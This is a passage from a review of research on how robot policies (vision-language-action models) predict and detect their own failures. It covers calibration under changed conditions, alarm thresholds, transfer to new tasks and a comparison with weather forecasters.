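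A robot that knew only its average success rate would predict its failures poorly when conditions changed. π0.5 succeeded on about 91% of attempts in the standard suites but only 54% in LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, camera position, instruction wording and other conditions. A constant forecast of 91% would therefore be about 38 percentage points too high on LIBERO-Plus overall, and 75 points too high with changed camera views, where the model succeeded 16% of the time.

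Huang and colleagues reported a calibration error of only 0.043 for their method on LIBERO-Plus, but they had refitted the Platt scaling for each new set of conditions. Their result shows that refitting on new outcomes can restore a robot's calibration, but not that the original calibration remains accurate when conditions change.

#### Alarms in new conditions

Rajaprakash and colleagues tested failure alarms on a real robot arm, using new objects, tasks, lighting and clutter. They scored the alarms by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. They then expanded the detector's training and calibration data with attempts that had distracting objects and reworded instructions.

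| VLA model | Standard detector | With the added attempts | Calling every attempt a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Preparing for change helped, but for π0 both detectors scored worse than an alarm that always sounds. All these results come from tests under changed conditions, so they do not show how much of the error the changes caused.

Jadhav and colleagues found that continually adjusting the threshold can prevent most of the problem. Their target was a false-alarm rate of 10% on successful attempts, and they updated the threshold after each success with Gibbs and Candès's rule. In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 10–12% in the first 20 attempts after a change and 9–10% in the next 40. With the fixed thresholds from *SAFE*, the rate ranged from 8% to 23% across the suites.

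The rule leaves the threshold unchanged after failed attempts because an alarm during one of those is correct. When the researchers adjusted the threshold after failures too, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%. Adjusting after every attempt pushes the alarm rate toward 10% of all attempts, so if 40% of attempts fail, the monitor can catch at most a quarter of the failures.

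Miscalibration returned even with the better rule in the hardest conditions, when the lighting and the objects changed together. False alarms then rose to between 19% and 37%.

None of these experiments changed only the mix of easy and hard tasks. New lighting makes a task harder, but it also changes the camera images the robot uses to judge its chances of success. A direct test would fit a correction to the robot's predictions in a room with mostly easy objects, then apply it unchanged in a room with mostly hard ones.

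### Gains stay close to the trained task

In the real-robot study, the fixed monitor's average discrimination fell from 0.62 on the task it was trained for to 0.54 after the switch to a new task. This is good evidence that self-assessment can be specific to a task. However, the switch also changed the policy, so the new task may not have caused the whole drop, and discrimination did not drop for π0.

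*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure. One version was right 34% of the time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, compared with 14% for guessing. On a real robot, its accuracy fell from 54% in familiar cases to 22% in unfamiliar ones, only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

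Some learning also appears to carry over from one task to the next. After the switch, the monitor that Jadhav and colleagues kept updating did better than one retrained from scratch on the new task, by 0.04 on average. In simulation, resetting the updated weights to their original values at each change also lowered discrimination on all five test suites.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues divided tasks into familiar and new ones in 21 random ways. They trained predictors with temporal-difference learning, which matches each estimate to the estimate at the next step and uses the real outcome at the end. With every model they tried, this gave better Brier scores on the new tasks than conventional training, which uses only the final outcome. The way a robot learns from outcomes can therefore affect how well its self-assessment transfers, although Brier scores alone do not show whether calibration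 or discrimination transferred.

Some detectors may transfer better because they rely on signals common to different robots. *Tri-Info* (2026) describes a detector based on measures from information theory that transferred to new conditions, including a real robot placing cups, while none of the older methods worked consistently. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on a real robot could outperform one trained only on real attempts. Even partial transfer would be valuable, since simulated failures are much easier to collect than real ones.

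*VLA-FAIL* (2026) supports combining signals. The researchers tested two methods on six real tasks, with roughly 80 attempts per policy. Each worked well on some tasks, but only the combination worked well on nearly all.

A robot can also keep a lesson from a failure as an explicit rule. In *iAm.md* (2026), a language model wrote a program for a simulated robot and added checks after failures. When the request changed, the program reused those checks and the robot completed the new task. This single demonstration suggests a kind of transfer that does not depend on similar confidence scores.

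None of the studies above includes the simple experiment of fitting a correction on one task and measuring calibration on another without refitting it. They measure discrimination or overall accuracy on new tasks, or refit the calibration first.

### How far the comparison with people holds

The main argument for comparing these robots with weather forecasters is that both learn from a sample of outcomes and make worse predictions when that sample stops being representative. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that a robot's alarm threshold is reliable only if the attempts used to calibrate it resemble those the robot makes in use. The Climate Prediction Center's forecasters had the same problem in the 1990s, when they relied on temperature records from earlier, cooler decades.

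#### Advantages of a robot

A robot can keep a complete record of its past results and apply it exactly. In the monitor from Jadhav and colleagues, an outcome loses half its weight only after about 690 more attempts. A person relying on memory is unlikely to weigh old results so consistently. The monitor does not need to store past attempts, and each decision takes only about 2 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

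Robots of the same design can also pool their records. A hundred robots that each make ten attempts a day would collect 1,000 outcomes daily. If they succeed 80% of the time, one day's estimate of their average success rate would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But pooling would hide a single robot with a worn gripper, just as pooled quiz answers hide differences between people.

A robot can also use a separate detector for unfamiliar situations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) train one network to imitate another that has fixed, random weights. The imitation is less accurate for unfamiliar inputs, so a large error is a warning. Their system raises an alarm only if the policy's choice of action is also uncertain, and it needs no examples of failure.

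The second condition is useful because an unfamiliar situation may be harmless. A wall of a new colour changes the camera image but may not affect the task. In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues found that a detector based only on unfamiliarity discriminated better than their updated monitor on one suite (0.81 against 0.75) but worse on another (0.66 against 0.74).

#### Disadvantages of a robot

A competent robot may have few failures to learn from. *FailureSpot* (2026) trained a detector for each policy on 90 attempts from three tasks. The best policy succeeded 81% of the time overall, so at that rate its training data would contain only about 17 failures. *Fail2Progress* (2025) notes that large networks typically can't learn from a single failure, and its method simulates similar situations to provide more examples.

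A worse problem is that a robot may not notice when it fails. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 1,000 simulated attempts labelled as successes and found that 48% were actually failures on one task and 32% on another. Automatic judges can make the same mistake. *Robometer* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose AI model, was strongly biased towards predicting success and missed many failures. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models controlling a robot sometimes treated a task as finished when it was not.

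Weather forecasters can check their predictions against a rain gauge, which does not depend on their own judgment. A robot without an equivalent can become miscalibrated by learning accurately from incorrect records. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time but records 30% of its failures as successes. Its recorded success rate will be 72%, so adjusting its confidence to match the record will make it overconfident by 12 percentage points. More attempts will not fix this, because the error is in the labels.

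False reports of success can also disrupt the task itself. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied robots in which a language model gives commands and a detector decides when each one is complete. Adding errors to 10% of the detector's decisions did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success hurt performance drastically, and missed successes hurt it less. The false reports probably caused the language model to move on too soon.

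Jadhav and colleagues tested how bad or missing feedback would affect their monitor. The table shows the change in discrimination and its range across five simulated suites.

| Change to the feedback | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of outcomes reversed | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| 50% of outcomes missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| Outcomes five attempts late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |

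Missing outcomes did the most harm on the real robots, which had far fewer outcomes to begin with. The researchers tested wrong labels by reversing outcomes at random. This test was mild in one respect, because silent failures all bias the record in the same direction.

A robot that stops whenever it expects to fail also loses feedback, because it never finds out which of those attempts would have succeeded. Forecasters still see whether it rains after they predict rain. Jadhav and colleagues simulated a robot that stopped at half of its first alarms and continued after the rest. Its discrimination fell by no more than 0.004 on any suite, which suggests that a robot can keep learning if it sometimes continues after an alarm. Continuing is only practical where a failed attempt does little damage.
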